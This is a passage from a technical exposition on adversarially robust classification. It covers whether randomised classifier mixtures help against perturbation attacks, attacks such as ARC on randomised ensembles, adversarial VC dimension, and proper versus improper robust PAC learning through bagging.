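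Two results on whether randomisation helps seem to contradict each other, but they concern different attackers. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proved that a mixture of classifiers can improve on any deterministic classifier. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proved that with two classes, for any mixture, some deterministic classifier is at least as good.

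### The game between attacker and defender

Pinot and colleagues treat robust classification with two classes as a zero-sum game. The defender chooses a classifier, and the attacker chooses a function for each class that moves every input in that class by at most ε. The attacker's gain is the classifier's error on the moved inputs.

A best response is a choice that does as well as possible against a given choice by the other player. A pure Nash equilibrium is a pair of non-random choices that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing alone.

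The Gaussian classes with means ±1 have a pure equilibrium when ε = 0.5. The classifier uses a threshold at 0, and the attack moves every − input up by 0.5 and every + input down by 0.5. The error is 0.309, as found earlier.

Pinot and colleagues call this kind of equilibrium trivial because it relies on pointless moves. The attacker shifts a + input from 3 to 2.5, where the classifier still labels it correctly, and shifts another + input at −1, which was already misclassified. To rule this out, they penalise the attacker by λ times either the share of inputs moved or the average distance moved, where λ is between 0 and 1. The penalty represents limited computing resources or the risk of detection.

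If the attacker incurs a penalty λ for each input it moves, it moves an input only when that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Against the threshold at 0, it moves + inputs between 0 and 0.5 to points below 0, and − inputs between −0.5 and 0 to points above 0. Every input between 0 and 0.5 is then a − input. The defender's best response is to swap the labels on the two strips next to the boundary, which gives an error of only 0.067 on the attacked data. But the attacker can then respond to the new classifier, whose robust error is 0.5 if we ignore the penalty.

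The same happens at any decision boundary. The attack removes the correctly classified inputs from the strips on either side of it, so the defender wants to relabel the strips, and there is no pure equilibrium. This argument requires a boundary. If one class is more likely at every input, a constant classifier and an attacker who does nothing form a pure equilibrium, although the published theorem makes no exception for this case.

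Pinot and colleagues conclude that an attack designed to work on every classifier is never as damaging as one tailored to a particular classifier, and that adversarial training never reaches a perfect defence. Both conclusions depend on the attacker's penalty for moving inputs. When there is no penalty and there are two classes, Pydi and Jog's theorem implies that an attacker who chooses an attack before seeing the classifier can do as much damage as one who sees it first.

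### Why mixing helps when attacks cost something

Let h₁ be any classifier with attackable inputs, and let h₂ be the defender's best response to the optimal attack on h₁. The penalised error is the error under attack minus the penalty on the attacker. Pinot and colleagues prove that using h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise gives a lower penalised error than always using h₁, whenever α is below 1 and above both λ and 1 − λ.

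In the Gaussian example, h₁ is the threshold at 0 and h₂ is the classifier with swapped strips. The table shows the attacker's net gain on a + input when λ = 0.5 and α = 0.75. The gains on − inputs are symmetric.

| Where the + input starts | Probability | Net gain against h₁ | Net gain against the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 |
| between 0 and 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
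| between −0.5 and 0 | 0.092 | 1 | 0.75 |
| below −0.5 | 0.067 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.234 | 0.173 |

Adding h₂ creates new weaknesses, but they are not worth attacking. For example, the attacker could move a + input from 0.7 to 0.3, where h₂ is wrong. This would raise the probability of an error from 0 to 0.25, but the penalty for the move would be 0.5.

If there is no penalty for moving points, the attacker can exploit these weaknesses too. The mixture's robust error is then 0.319, slightly worse than the 0.309 of the threshold classifier alone.

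### Mixed equilibria

Mixing can also help against an attacker who pays nothing, if the defender has only a few classifiers to choose from. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, give an example with three inputs. A − input at 0 has probability 1/2, and + inputs at −1 and 1 have probability 1/4 each. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers:

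- f₁ outputs + below −1/2 and − elsewhere;
- f₂ outputs + above 1/2 and − elsewhere.

Each classifier alone has robust error 1. The attacker moves the + inputs to 0, where both classifiers output −, and moves the − input to the side that the classifier labels +. Against an even mixture, the attacker has to guess which side to move the − input to and is right half the time, so the robust error falls to 3/4.

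If the attacker always moves the − input to 1, the defender can lower the error to 1/2 by always using f₁. But if the attacker tosses a coin to choose the side, the error is 3/4 for f₁, f₂ and every mixture of them. The even mixture and the coin-tossing attack therefore form a mixed Nash equilibrium, in which each player's random strategy is a best response to the other's.

Meunier and colleagues generalise this to any family of classifiers, under mild conditions on the loss. The lowest error that a mixture can guarantee equals the highest error that a randomised attack can guarantee. This holds because the expected error is linear in each player's probabilities and the attacker's possible strategies form a convex and compact set. The attacker always has an optimal strategy. The defender can get arbitrarily close to the optimum, and can attain it if the family is finite.

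For a finite list of classifiers, the robust error is a convex function of their probabilities, so a gradient method can find the best mixture. But each step requires the worst perturbation of every training example, and finding these is usually NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is believed to exist. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) avoids this by also fixing a finite list of attacks. Linear programming can then solve the game between attacks and defences efficiently, but the resulting mixture is optimal only against the attacks on the list.

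A mixed equilibrium can exist even when mixing does not help, because the theorem also holds for families in which one classifier is at least as good as every mixture. In the three-input example, a classifier that always outputs − has robust error 1/2, lower than that of any mixture of f₁ and f₂. Meunier and colleagues' simulation has a similar layout, with one cluster of − inputs between two clusters of + inputs. The best mixture of 10 linear classifiers was more robust than the best single one when ε exceeded 2, but the comparison did not include classifiers that label a band in the middle −.

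### Turning a randomised classifier into deterministic ones

For two classes, let p(z) be the probability that a randomised classifier outputs + at z. For each threshold t between 0 and 1, let h_t be the deterministic classifier that outputs + where p(z) > t and − elsewhere. Then

robust error of the randomised classifier = average, over t uniform between 0 and 1, of the robust error of h_t.

To see this, let x be an input labelled −, and let M be the largest value of p on U(x). The attacker's best point makes the randomised classifier wrong with probability M. The classifier h_t makes a robust error on x exactly when t < M, which holds for a fraction M of the thresholds. For an input labelled +, let m be the smallest value of p on U(x). The randomised classifier is wrong with probability 1 − m at the worst point, and h_t makes a robust error exactly when t ≥ m, which holds for a fraction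 1 − m of the thresholds. (If p only approaches M or m without reaching it, this affects at most one threshold and does not change the average.) Averaging over all examples gives the formula.

An average cannot be lower than every number in it, so at least one h_t has robust error no higher than the randomised classifier's. This result is due to Gnecco Heredia and colleagues and holds for any source of randomness. Each h_t is a weighted vote if the randomised classifier is a mixture, or a smoothed classifier with a cut-off that may differ from 1/2 if the randomness is noise added to the input.

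The best cut-off need not be 1/2. Suppose the defender uses f₁ with probability 0.6 and f₂ with probability 0.4. The robust error is 0.8, and thresholding gives three classifiers:

| Threshold | Resulting classifier | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | + on both sides, − in the middle | 1 |
| from 0.4 to 0.6 | f₁ | 1 |
| 0.6 and above | always − | 1/2 |

The average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.8, which matches the formula. A majority vote gives f₁, which is worse than the mixture, but a threshold of 0.6 gives a classifier that is better than the mixture.

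The formula works because all the thresholded classifiers share a worst point. For an input labelled −, the point with the largest p(z) fools every h_t that the attacker can fool at all, so knowing t would not help the attacker. The classifiers f₁ and f₂ have no such common point, so a random choice between them beats either one.

### When a mixture helps

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also measure the advantage of a mixture over its own members. At each example, take the probability of drawing a classifier that the attacker could fool there, and subtract the largest probability of an error that a single perturbation can cause. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after the game in which one player tries to match the other's coin. Then

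robust error of the mixture = average robust error of its members − average gap.

For the even mixture of f₁ and f₂, the gap is 1/2 at the − input and 0 at the + inputs. The average gap is 1/4, so the mixture's robust error is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. A mixture beats the best classifier in the given class exactly when its average gap exceeds the difference between the members' average robust error and the lowest robust error in the class.

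Whether mixing can beat every single classifier depends on the class of deterministic classifiers. In one example with four inputs in the plane, no linear classifier has robust error below 1/3, but an even mixture of two linear classifiers achieves 1/4. Mixing never helps if the class is closed under union and intersection, meaning that the union and intersection of any two classifiers' + regions are also + regions of classifiers in the class. For a finite mixture, the + region of h_t is the set of points where members with total probability above t output +. This set is a union of intersections of the members' + regions, so h_t is already in the class. Thresholds on the line that all output + on the right are closed under union and intersection, but linear classifiers in the plane are not, nor is a class that contains only f₁ and f₂.

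Penalising the attacker for each input it moves can make mixing useful even when the defender may use any classifier, because the thresholding formula no longer holds. With two classes and a penalty of λ per moved input, however, a mixture's penalised error is at most λ below that of the best deterministic classifier. This is because some h_t has robust error no higher than the mixture's when there is no penalty, and adding the penalty lowers the mixture's error by at most λ. If λ = 0.01, mixing can reduce the penalised error by at most one percentage point.

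With three or more classes, mixing can beat every deterministic classifier even if the adversary faces no penalty for moving inputs, as in the example of three inputs in a triangle whose balls overlap only in pairs. Thresholding fails there because, at a point where two labels each have probability 1/2, both exceed any threshold below 1/2, but a deterministic classifier can output only one of them. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) uses graph theory to study this case for discrete data.

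Image networks have many classes and a limited size, so none of these theorems rules out a benefit from mixing such networks. Experiments are needed to measure how large any benefit is.

### The reported gain on CIFAR-10

Pinot and colleagues built a mixture with a method they call Boosted Adversarial Training. They trained one network adversarially, generated adversarial examples against it, and trained a second network on those examples in the ordinary way. The mixture uses the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per value, they reported 0.55 accuracy under attack, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.40 and 0.26.

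Their main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that increases the loss and brings it back within the allowed distance of the original. To attack the mixture, they used the average loss of the two networks, weighted by the probability of choosing each one.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) show in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that this attack can miss perturbations that work. For example, it can fail against an even mixture of two linear classifiers whose boundaries are at right angles, when an input lies 0.8 from each boundary and the attacker can move it by a Euclidean distance of up to 1. Moving the input straight towards either boundary fools one classifier, so the mixture is wrong half the time. But if the classifiers have weight vectors of equal length, the gradient of the average loss points midway between these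 two directions. A move of length 1 that way brings the input only 0.71 closer to each boundary, so it fools neither classifier.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), goes through the classifiers one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each, it tries a step towards the nearest decision boundary and keeps it only if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise. They prove that for linear classifiers with two classes, if every member classifies the original input correctly and some allowed perturbation fools at least one of them, ARC finds a perturbation that lowers the mixture's accuracy, though not always the one that lowers it most. The guarantee does not extend to deep networks.

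They retrained the 2020 defence with five kinds of network on CIFAR-10. The table gives percentage accuracy when each pixel value can change by up to 8/255.

| Network | One adversarially trained network, PGD | Mixture, PGD on the average loss | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2 | 59.3 | 44.6 |
| VGG-16 | 49.0 | 57.8 | 42.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7 | 61.6 | 47.4 |
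| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9 | 63.9 | 48.7 |

Under ARC, every mixture was less accurate than the single network. That comparison somewhat favours the single network, because it was tested only against PGD. But Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the mixing probabilities for ResNet-20 and tested every version against ARC. Accuracy was highest when the first network had probability 1, that is, with no mixing.

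Running PGD with ten random restarts weakened the attack, raising the ResNet-20 mixture's measured accuracy from 61.1% to 63.0%. This can happen because PGD searches for a perturbation with a high average loss, and a perturbation with a higher average loss sometimes fools fewer networks.

Another of their experiments used three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network was about 87% accurate on perturbations designed against another of the three. An even mixture of them was 43.4% accurate under PGD but only 14.9% accurate under ARC. Low transfer therefore does not show that networks have no common weak points, since an attack on one network does not search for them.

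### How much a mixture can gain

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, derive limits that apply to any classifiers, including deep networks. Suppose two classifiers have robust errors η₁ and η₂. Let g be the probability of an example on which the attacker can fool either classifier but never both with the same perturbation. If the defender uses the first classifier with probability α, the robust error is

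αη₁ + (1 − α)η₂ − g × (the smaller of α and 1 − α).

As a function of α, this is two straight lines that meet at α = 1/2, so the minimum is at 0, 1/2 or 1. An even mixture beats both classifiers exactly when g > |η₁ − η₂|, and its robust error is then ½(η₁ + η₂ − g). Otherwise, the defender does best to use only the better classifier. Probabilities such as 0.9 and 0.1, which grid searches had found to be optimal for the 2020 defence, can never be the only optimum.

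Similar reasoning shows that the accuracy of 0.55 reported in 2020 was too high. Dbouk and Shanbhag assume that an attacker can fool the second network in that defence on every image (a robust error of 1). Suppose the first network is as robust as the adversarially trained network in the comparison, which an attack fooled on 58% of images. On those images, attacking the first network makes the mixture wrong with probability at least 0.8. On the remaining 42%, attacking the second network makes the mixture wrong with probability 0.2. The robust error is therefore at least 0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.548, so the accuracy under the best attack is at most about 0.45.

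In a larger mixture, the members have robust errors η₁ to η_M, sorted from smallest to largest. The mixture's robust error is at least the smallest of η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3, …, η_M/M, and at most η_M. If four networks each have robust error 0.5, a mixture of them therefore has robust error between 0.125 and 0.5. Reaching 0.125 would require that no perturbation fools two of the networks at once. A classifier that averages the networks' scores has no comparable upper bound and can be less robust than every member.

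Guided by these limits, Dbouk and Shanbhag developed a training method called BARRE. It trains networks one after another on attacks against the whole mixture, including the network in training, so that no member is easy to fool. Against ARC attacks on CIFAR-10, a mixture of four ResNet-18 networks trained with BARRE was 52.1% accurate, compared with 48.7% for one adversarially trained network. Most of this gain did not require BARRE, since four networks adversarially trained independently from different random starting points achieved 51.4%. Meunier and colleagues had earlier reported a gain of just over one percentage point from mixing, but they measured it with adapted gradient attacks, before ARC existed.

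Even the BARRE figures may be too high, because a stronger attack could lower them. *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (Gnecco-Heredia et al., 2023) describes two properties that a good attack on mixtures should have, argues that no existing attack had both, and proposes a new one, the lattice climber attack. The attack's guarantees, like ARC's, are for binary linear classifiers.

In Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests, a deterministic ensemble that averages the scores of four ResNet-18 networks also reached about 52%. The ensemble runs all four networks for every image, while the mixture runs only one. Randomisation therefore saved three quarters of the computation in these tests, but the mixture was no more robust than the ensemble.

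## Is minimising robust error on the training sample enough?

Adversarial training reduces a network's robust error on the training sample, but the goal is low robust error on the population. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension d closes this gap. Once the sample is large enough, the error on the sample is close to the error on the population for every classifier in the class at once, which is called uniform convergence. For robust error, it means that with probability at least 1 − δ,

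|robust error of h on the sample − robust error of h on the population| ≤ α for every h in the class.

RERM then outputs a classifier ĥ whose population error is within 2α of that of h*, the best classifier in the class. The population error of ĥ is at most α above its sample error, which is no higher than the sample error of h*. The sample error of h* is in turn at most α above the population error of h*.

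The guarantee has to cover every classifier because RERM chooses ĥ after seeing the sample. A class with many classifiers may contain one that does well on the sample by luck.

### Finite classes and small covers

For a class of N classifiers and a sample of m examples, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that any classifier's sample error differs from its population error by more than α. The bound is 2Ne^(−2mα²). For the 2^100 − 1 conjunctions on 100 bits, 14,601 examples are enough for α = 0.05 and a failure probability of 5%. This bound does not depend on the perturbation set, so the same number of examples is enough for every attacker.

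Bubeck and colleagues use a similar argument as evidence that a shortage of data is not the main cause of fragility. They start from a list of N possible pairs of class distributions, each of which has a classifier with robust error at most η in both classes. RERM over these N classifiers achieves robust error η + γ with on the order of (η + γ) ln N / γ² examples. This gives their figure of order n examples for the Gaussian problem of Schmidt and colleagues, which has essentially 2^n possible pairs in n dimensions.

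An infinite family of pairs needs a cover, a finite list that comes close to every pair. Bubeck and colleagues allow a pair to differ from its nearest entry in two ways. A small share γ of the probability may move any distance, and the rest may move by up to ε′. The first adds γ to the robust error. The second reduces the radius of the guarantee from ε to ε − ε′, because the ball of radius ε − ε′ around a moved input lies inside the ball of radius ε around the original.

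For example, suppose − inputs are uniform between t − 1 and t − 0.3 and + inputs are uniform between t + 0.3 and t + 1, for some unknown t between 0 and 10. A threshold at t has zero robust error for ε = 0.3. The 50 pairs of distributions with t = 0.1, 0.3, …, 9.9 form a cover, since any other pair is a shift of one of them by at most 0.1. So a threshold at one of these 50 values has zero robust error for ε = 0.2. With 135 examples, RERM over these 50 thresholds has robust error at most 5% for ε = 0.2, with probability at least 95%.

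Bubeck and colleagues also bound the size of the cover when a neural network with bounded weights can approximately generate each class's inputs from Gaussian noise. Their conclusion about how much data is needed therefore depends on how well such a generator describes real images. It also does not account for computing time, and RERM may have to search an exponentially long list.

### The adversarial VC dimension

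For a general infinite class, the answer depends on how many patterns of robust errors the classifiers can produce. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal introduced the adversarial VC dimension in 2018 to measure this. It is the largest number of labelled examples such that, for every subset of them, some classifier in the class makes robust errors on exactly that subset. Without an attacker, it equals d.

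Montasser explains in his thesis that if the adversarial VC dimension v is finite, uniform convergence holds with on the order of (v + ln(1/δ))/α² examples. RERM then learns the class robustly, even in the agnostic setting.

Halfspaces output + on one side of a hyperplane and − on the other, and in n-dimensional space their VC dimension is n + 1. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal proved that it remains n + 1 when an attacker can move inputs by up to ε in some norm.

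To see why it is no larger, let a halfspace output + where w·x > b, and define its margin on an example as y(w·x − b), with y = ±1. An attacker can lower every margin by the same amount, s = ε‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the most that a perturbation of length 1 can change w·x. The halfspace therefore makes no robust error on an example exactly when its margin on that example exceeds s, apart from ties, which a slight shift of the boundary removes.

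The margins of any n + 2 examples are linear in the n + 1 numbers that make up w and b, so there are coefficients a₁, …, a_(n+2), not all zero, for which the sum of a_i × margin_i is 0 for every halfspace. We can assume the coefficients add up to at least 0, since otherwise we can reverse all their signs. Suppose some halfspace made robust errors exactly on the examples whose coefficients are not positive. Then margin_i − s would be positive wherever a_i is positive and negative wherever a_i is negative, so the sum of a_i(margin_i − s) would be positive. But this sum equals −s times the sum of the coefficients, which is at most 0. So no halfspace produces this pattern of errors.

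The dimension is also at least n + 1. Halfspaces can label the n + 1 corners of a simplex (a triangle in the plane) in every way. If the simplex is large enough, they can do so with every corner further than ε from the halfspace's boundary.

For other classes and attackers, the adversarial VC dimension can be smaller or larger than d:

| Class | What the attacker can do | VC dimension | Adversarial VC dimension |
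|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces in n dimensions | move an input by up to ε | n + 1 | n + 1 |
| Halfspaces in n dimensions | change one coordinate without limit | n + 1 | n |
| All classifiers on an infinite set | replace any input with any other | infinite | 1 |
| Classifiers that output + at a single point of the plane | move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε | 1 | 3 |

In the second row, a halfspace that uses the unprotected coordinate makes a robust error on every example, so only halfspaces in the other n − 1 coordinates can produce different patterns. In the third row, every non-constant classifier makes a robust error on every example, and the two constant classifiers cannot produce all four patterns on two examples.

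The last row shows how an attacker can make a simple class complicated. Suppose three inputs have label − and each is at distance ε from the other two. The classifier that outputs + only at p makes a robust error on an input exactly when p lies in the disc of radius ε around that input. The three discs overlap like a Venn diagram, so p can lie in any combination of them, and all eight error patterns are possible. Four discs cannot overlap in all 16 ways, so the dimension is 3.

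### At most k perturbations

Montasser gives a short proof that the adversarial VC dimension of a class with VC dimension d is at most of order d log k when every perturbation set has at most k points. The robust errors of a classifier on m examples depend only on its outputs at the perturbed points, of which there are at most mk. By Sauer's lemma, the class can label mk points in at most (emk/d)^d ways. Producing all 2^m error patterns therefore requires 2^m ≤ (emk/d)^d, which gives the bound. For d = 10, the inequality limits m to 116 when k = 100 and to 260 when k is a million.

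Montasser credits this bound to a 2022 paper by Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour. Their 2018 version, *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, had a larger bound, of order dk log k, because its proof allowed a different classifier at each of the k perturbations, whereas the attacker faces the same classifier at all of them. The 2018 paper also stated the bound for mixtures of classifiers, but that part of the proof has a gap, because it multiplies an inequality by random signs and a minus sign reverses the inequality.

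Digital images have finite perturbation sets, but k is enormous. For CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 8/255 per value, k is 17^3,072, which makes the bound on the adversarial VC dimension about 12,600 times d.

Other early work avoided counting perturbations by using Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the losses of classifiers in a class can match random signs on the sample. In 2018, Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, and separately Khim and Loh, used it to bound robust error for linear classifiers and neural networks through surrogate losses. The linear case is simple because an attack lowers every margin by the same ε‖w‖*. The average of m random signs is typically about 1/√m in size, so the attack adds at most ε/√m times the largest ‖w‖* to the complexity of the margins. These bounds also rely on uniform convergence, so they justify choosing the classifier that does best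 on the sample.

### A class that no proper learner can learn robustly

Uniform convergence can fail when perturbation sets are infinite, even if d = 1. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) prove that some classes with VC dimension at most 1 have no proper robust learner, even in the realisable setting. RERM therefore fails to robustly learn these classes, as does every other rule that chooses a member of the class.

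The smallest version has three inputs, 10, 20 and 30, all with label +, and ε = 1. The class contains three classifiers, which output + everywhere except at 10.5, 20.5 and 30.5 respectively, where they output −. Each classifier is correct on all three inputs but makes a robust error on one of them.

Suppose two of the three inputs have probability 1/2 each, and the learner does not know which two. It sees one example, the input 10, which rules out the first classifier. If the other possible input is 20, the second classifier has robust error 1/2 and the third has 0. If it is 30, the errors are swapped. The sample is the same in both cases, so a proper learner can only guess, and its robust error averaged over the two cases is at least 1/4.

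The construction for a sample of m examples works in the same way:

1. Choose 3m inputs with label + whose perturbation sets do not overlap.
2. For every group of m of these inputs, include one classifier that outputs − at one point in the perturbation set of each input in the group, and + everywhere else. Use new points for every classifier, and never one of the 3m inputs themselves.
3. Let the data be uniform over 2m of the inputs. Exactly one classifier in the class has zero robust error, namely the one whose exceptional points lie near the other m inputs.

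The VC dimension is at most 1 because no two points can receive all four combinations of labels. If one classifier outputs − at both points, every other classifier outputs + at both, so no classifier gives them different labels. Otherwise, no classifier outputs − at both. Yet the classifiers can make robust errors on any m of the 3m inputs, so the adversarial VC dimension is at least m.

A learner with m examples sees at most m of the 2m inputs that can occur. If it sees exactly m, then 2m inputs remain unseen, and half of them can occur. Every classifier in the class makes robust errors on m inputs, so a proper learner does best by choosing one whose errors are all on unseen inputs. On average, m/2 of these errors are on inputs that can occur, so the average robust error is (m/2)/(2m) = 1/4. Repeated examples give the learner less information and increase this average.

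That average is over all choices of the 2m inputs, so for every proper learner, at least one choice gives an average robust error of at least 1/4. Since robust error never exceeds 1, for that choice it is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

So far, each sample size has its own class. Montasser and colleagues combine these into one class by giving each sample size its own group of inputs, far from the other groups. A classifier built for one group outputs − on the inputs of every other group, so it is useless there. The VC dimension is still at most 1, but no sample size is enough for every distribution.

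RERM succeeds on any particular distribution in this construction if it has enough data. Once the sample contains all 2m possible inputs, only one classifier has zero robust error on it, and RERM finds it. But m can be arbitrarily large, so no sample size fixed in advance is enough for every distribution.

The construction also requires very large perturbation sets. For m = 10, it uses about 30 million classifiers, and each perturbation set contains about 10 million exceptional points. Montasser and colleagues note that when each input has at most k perturbations, the construction still forces a proper learner to use on the order of log k examples. The log k factor in the earlier bound is therefore sometimes unavoidable for proper learners.

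### Consequences for adversarial training

The theorem shows that a finite VC dimension alone cannot justify adversarial training, but it doesn't show that adversarial training fails for neural networks. The proof uses classifiers with isolated errors, placed so that the training examples don't reveal where the errors are on unseen inputs. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether any neural network class of practical interest has the same problem. Halfspaces don't, because their adversarial VC dimension is finite.

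Experiments do not answer this question either. Montasser and colleagues cite Schmidt and colleagues' finding that the gap between training and test error can be much larger for robust error than for ordinary error. This could happen because uniform convergence fails for the class of networks, or because the adversarial VC dimension is finite but the training set is too small. The positive theorems are of little use for large networks. If a network can fit every possible labelling of its training images, d is at least the number of images, so the VC bounds guarantee nothing.

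Adversarial training also only approximates RERM, since it minimises a surrogate loss and its attacks can miss the worst perturbation. The theorem applies even to exact RERM, so fixing both flaws would not avoid it. It also applies to learners that use regularisation or early stopping, as long as they must still output a member of the class.

An improper learner can avoid the problem because it may output a classifier outside the class. In the example with three inputs, the majority vote of the three classifiers is such a classifier. It outputs + everywhere, because only one of the three outputs − at each exceptional point. It therefore has zero robust error whichever two inputs can occur.

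## How many examples suffice when the learner may output any classifier?

An improper learner can output a majority vote, which can be robust even when no learner could find a robust member of the class. Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that an improper learner can robustly learn every class with finite VC dimension d, whatever the perturbation sets. Their bound on the number of examples can be exponential in d, but two preprints from August and September 2026 reduce it to the number that ordinary learning needs, up to a constant factor.

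### Boosting and compression

The 2019 learner builds a vote with no robust errors on the training sample, in four steps (for the realisable setting):

1. Run RERM on every group of about d training examples and keep all the resulting classifiers.
2. List every perturbation of every training example. The list may be infinite, but two points with the same label can count as one if every classifier from step 1 treats them alike. At most (e²m/d)^(dd*) points then remain, where m is the sample size and d* the dual VC dimension.
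3. Apply boosting, which builds an accurate vote from weak classifiers. Each round gives more weight to points that earlier classifiers got wrong and adds a classifier with weighted error below 1/3. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the votes are correct at every point on the list.
4. Keep about d* of these classifiers, chosen so that the majority is still correct everywhere on the list.

Step 1 always supplies the suitable classifier that step 3 needs in each round. By ordinary PAC theory, the weighted list contains a set of about d points such that any classifier in the class that is correct on all of them has weighted error below 1/3. RERM trained on the original examples behind those points is correct on all perturbations of those examples, including the points themselves.

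The final vote depends on only about dd* training examples, because each of its d* members comes from about d of them. This bounds its error on the population. Suppose a rule builds a classifier from k of the m examples. For any fixed choice of the k, the other m − k examples are a fresh test, and a classifier with robust error above α makes no robust errors on them with probability at most (1 − α)^(m−k). There are at most m^k choices, so the probability that any choice gives a classifier that passes this test despite having robust error above α is at most m^k(1 − α)^(m−k). For k = 20 and α = 0.05, about 3,230 examples bring this bound below 5%. In general, the number of examples needed grows like dd*/α, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 10, d* can be as large as 2,047.

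### The best learner for a given attacker

A finite d is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. The class of all classifiers has infinite d, yet one example is enough to learn it when the attacker can replace any input with any other, because only the two constant classifiers can then be robust. *Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) describes a learner that is close to the best possible for every class and perturbation map.

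The 2022 learner uses a graph whose nodes are all datasets of m examples that some classifier in the class labels without robust errors. A link joins two datasets that differ in a single example if the two differing examples have opposite labels and their perturbation sets share a point z. When the learner has seen the m − 1 common examples and must label z, either dataset could be the true one. The learner therefore gives every link a direction in advance and predicts the differing example's label in the dataset that the link points to. The largest number of examples in any one dataset that have a link pointing away from that dataset, divided by m, bounds the learner's expected robust error, so the learner chooses directions that minimise this number.

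With 2m − 1 examples, this learner's worst expected robust error is at most four times the best that any learner can guarantee with m examples. The graph also yields a dimension that is finite exactly when the class is robustly learnable, and that determines the number of examples needed up to logarithmic factors. The result is only of theoretical use because the graph contains every possible dataset. However, the learner easily handles the class on which all proper learners fail. No classifier in that class outputs − on a whole perturbation set, so no dataset contains the label − and the graph has no links. The learner therefore outputs + everywhere without any training data.

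The same paper shows that a learner may need to know the perturbation sets of inputs outside the sample. Suppose the inputs come in pairs, one labelled + and one labelled −, with a third point between them. For each pair, a coin toss decides which input the attacker can move to the middle point. The class contains every labelling of the middle points. A learner that knows all the perturbation sets can label every middle point correctly without data. A learner that knows only those of its training examples, as in adversarial training, has to guess on unseen pairs. With m examples and 3m equally likely pairs, at least 2/3 of the pairs are unseen. In each, the attacker can move one of the two inputs, and the guess is wrong half the time, so the average robust error is at least 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6. This class has infinite VC dimension, so the example does not rule out guarantees in terms of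 d for such learners.

### Bagging

Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, give such guarantees. In the realisable setting, both prove that an improper learner has, with probability at least 1 − δ,

robust error ≤ C × (d + ln(1/δ))/m,

where C is a constant that does not depend on the class, the distribution or the perturbation sets. Robust error α therefore takes on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/α examples. No learner can improve on this order for every attacker, because an attacker who cannot move anything leaves the ordinary learning problem, which already needs that many.

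Both papers are recent preprints that other researchers have had little time to check, but they prove the realisable bound independently and in different ways. One of the proofs is short enough to give here in full.

Both learners use bagging, an old method that trains the same algorithm on many random parts of the sample and takes a vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri call their version binomial bagging:

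1. Toss a fair coin for each training example to decide whether to keep it.
2. Run RERM on the examples kept.
3. Do this for all 2^m possible outcomes of the coin tosses.
4. Output the majority vote of the resulting classifiers.

### Why the vote succeeds where one RERM fails

Let f_S be the classifier that RERM outputs on a random sample S. Its expected robust error is

average over (x, y) of P over S [ some z in U(x) has f_S(z) ≠ y ].

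For some classes this stays above a fixed value at every sample size, if the distribution is chosen to suit. Now let the attacker choose z before S is drawn:

average over (x, y) of the largest value, over z in U(x), of P over S [ f_S(z) ≠ y ].

This is the robust error of a randomised classifier that draws a new training sample for each query. Montasser proves that this error is at most of order d/m, up to a logarithmic factor.

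To see why, let φ(x) be the worst z for each x. This map is fixed because it depends on the distribution and on RERM but not on the sample. If we replace every input x by φ(x), the class still has VC dimension at most d on the new inputs and RERM still makes no mistakes on its training examples, so the bound from ordinary learning theory applies. The argument fails for a single RERM because the attacker then chooses z after seeing f_S, so the map would depend on the sample.

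A majority vote is wrong at z only if at least half of its members are wrong there. Its robust error is therefore at most twice the error of a randomly drawn member when the attacker must choose z before the member is drawn. Montasser removes the logarithmic factor for the vote by squaring the share of members that are wrong at the worst z and averaging the result. This average is of order d/m, and the vote's robust error is at most four times the average.

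### Counting the mistakes of the vote

Hanneke and Shaeiri bound the number of leave-one-out mistakes that binomial bagging makes. Take any sample of m examples that some classifier in the class labels without robust errors. For each example i, train the vote on the other examples and count a mistake if it makes a robust error on example i. Let q be the number of mistakes. For each mistake i, fix a perturbation z_i at which the vote trained without example i is wrong.

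The first step shows that many subsets produce classifiers with many errors. Half of the 2^m subsets of the sample omit example i, and at least half of the classifiers trained on those are wrong at z_i. So at least a quarter of all the classifiers are wrong at z_i, and the average number of errors per classifier on the q points is at least q/4. No classifier is wrong at more than q points, so at least 1/16 of the classifiers are wrong at q/5 or more of them.

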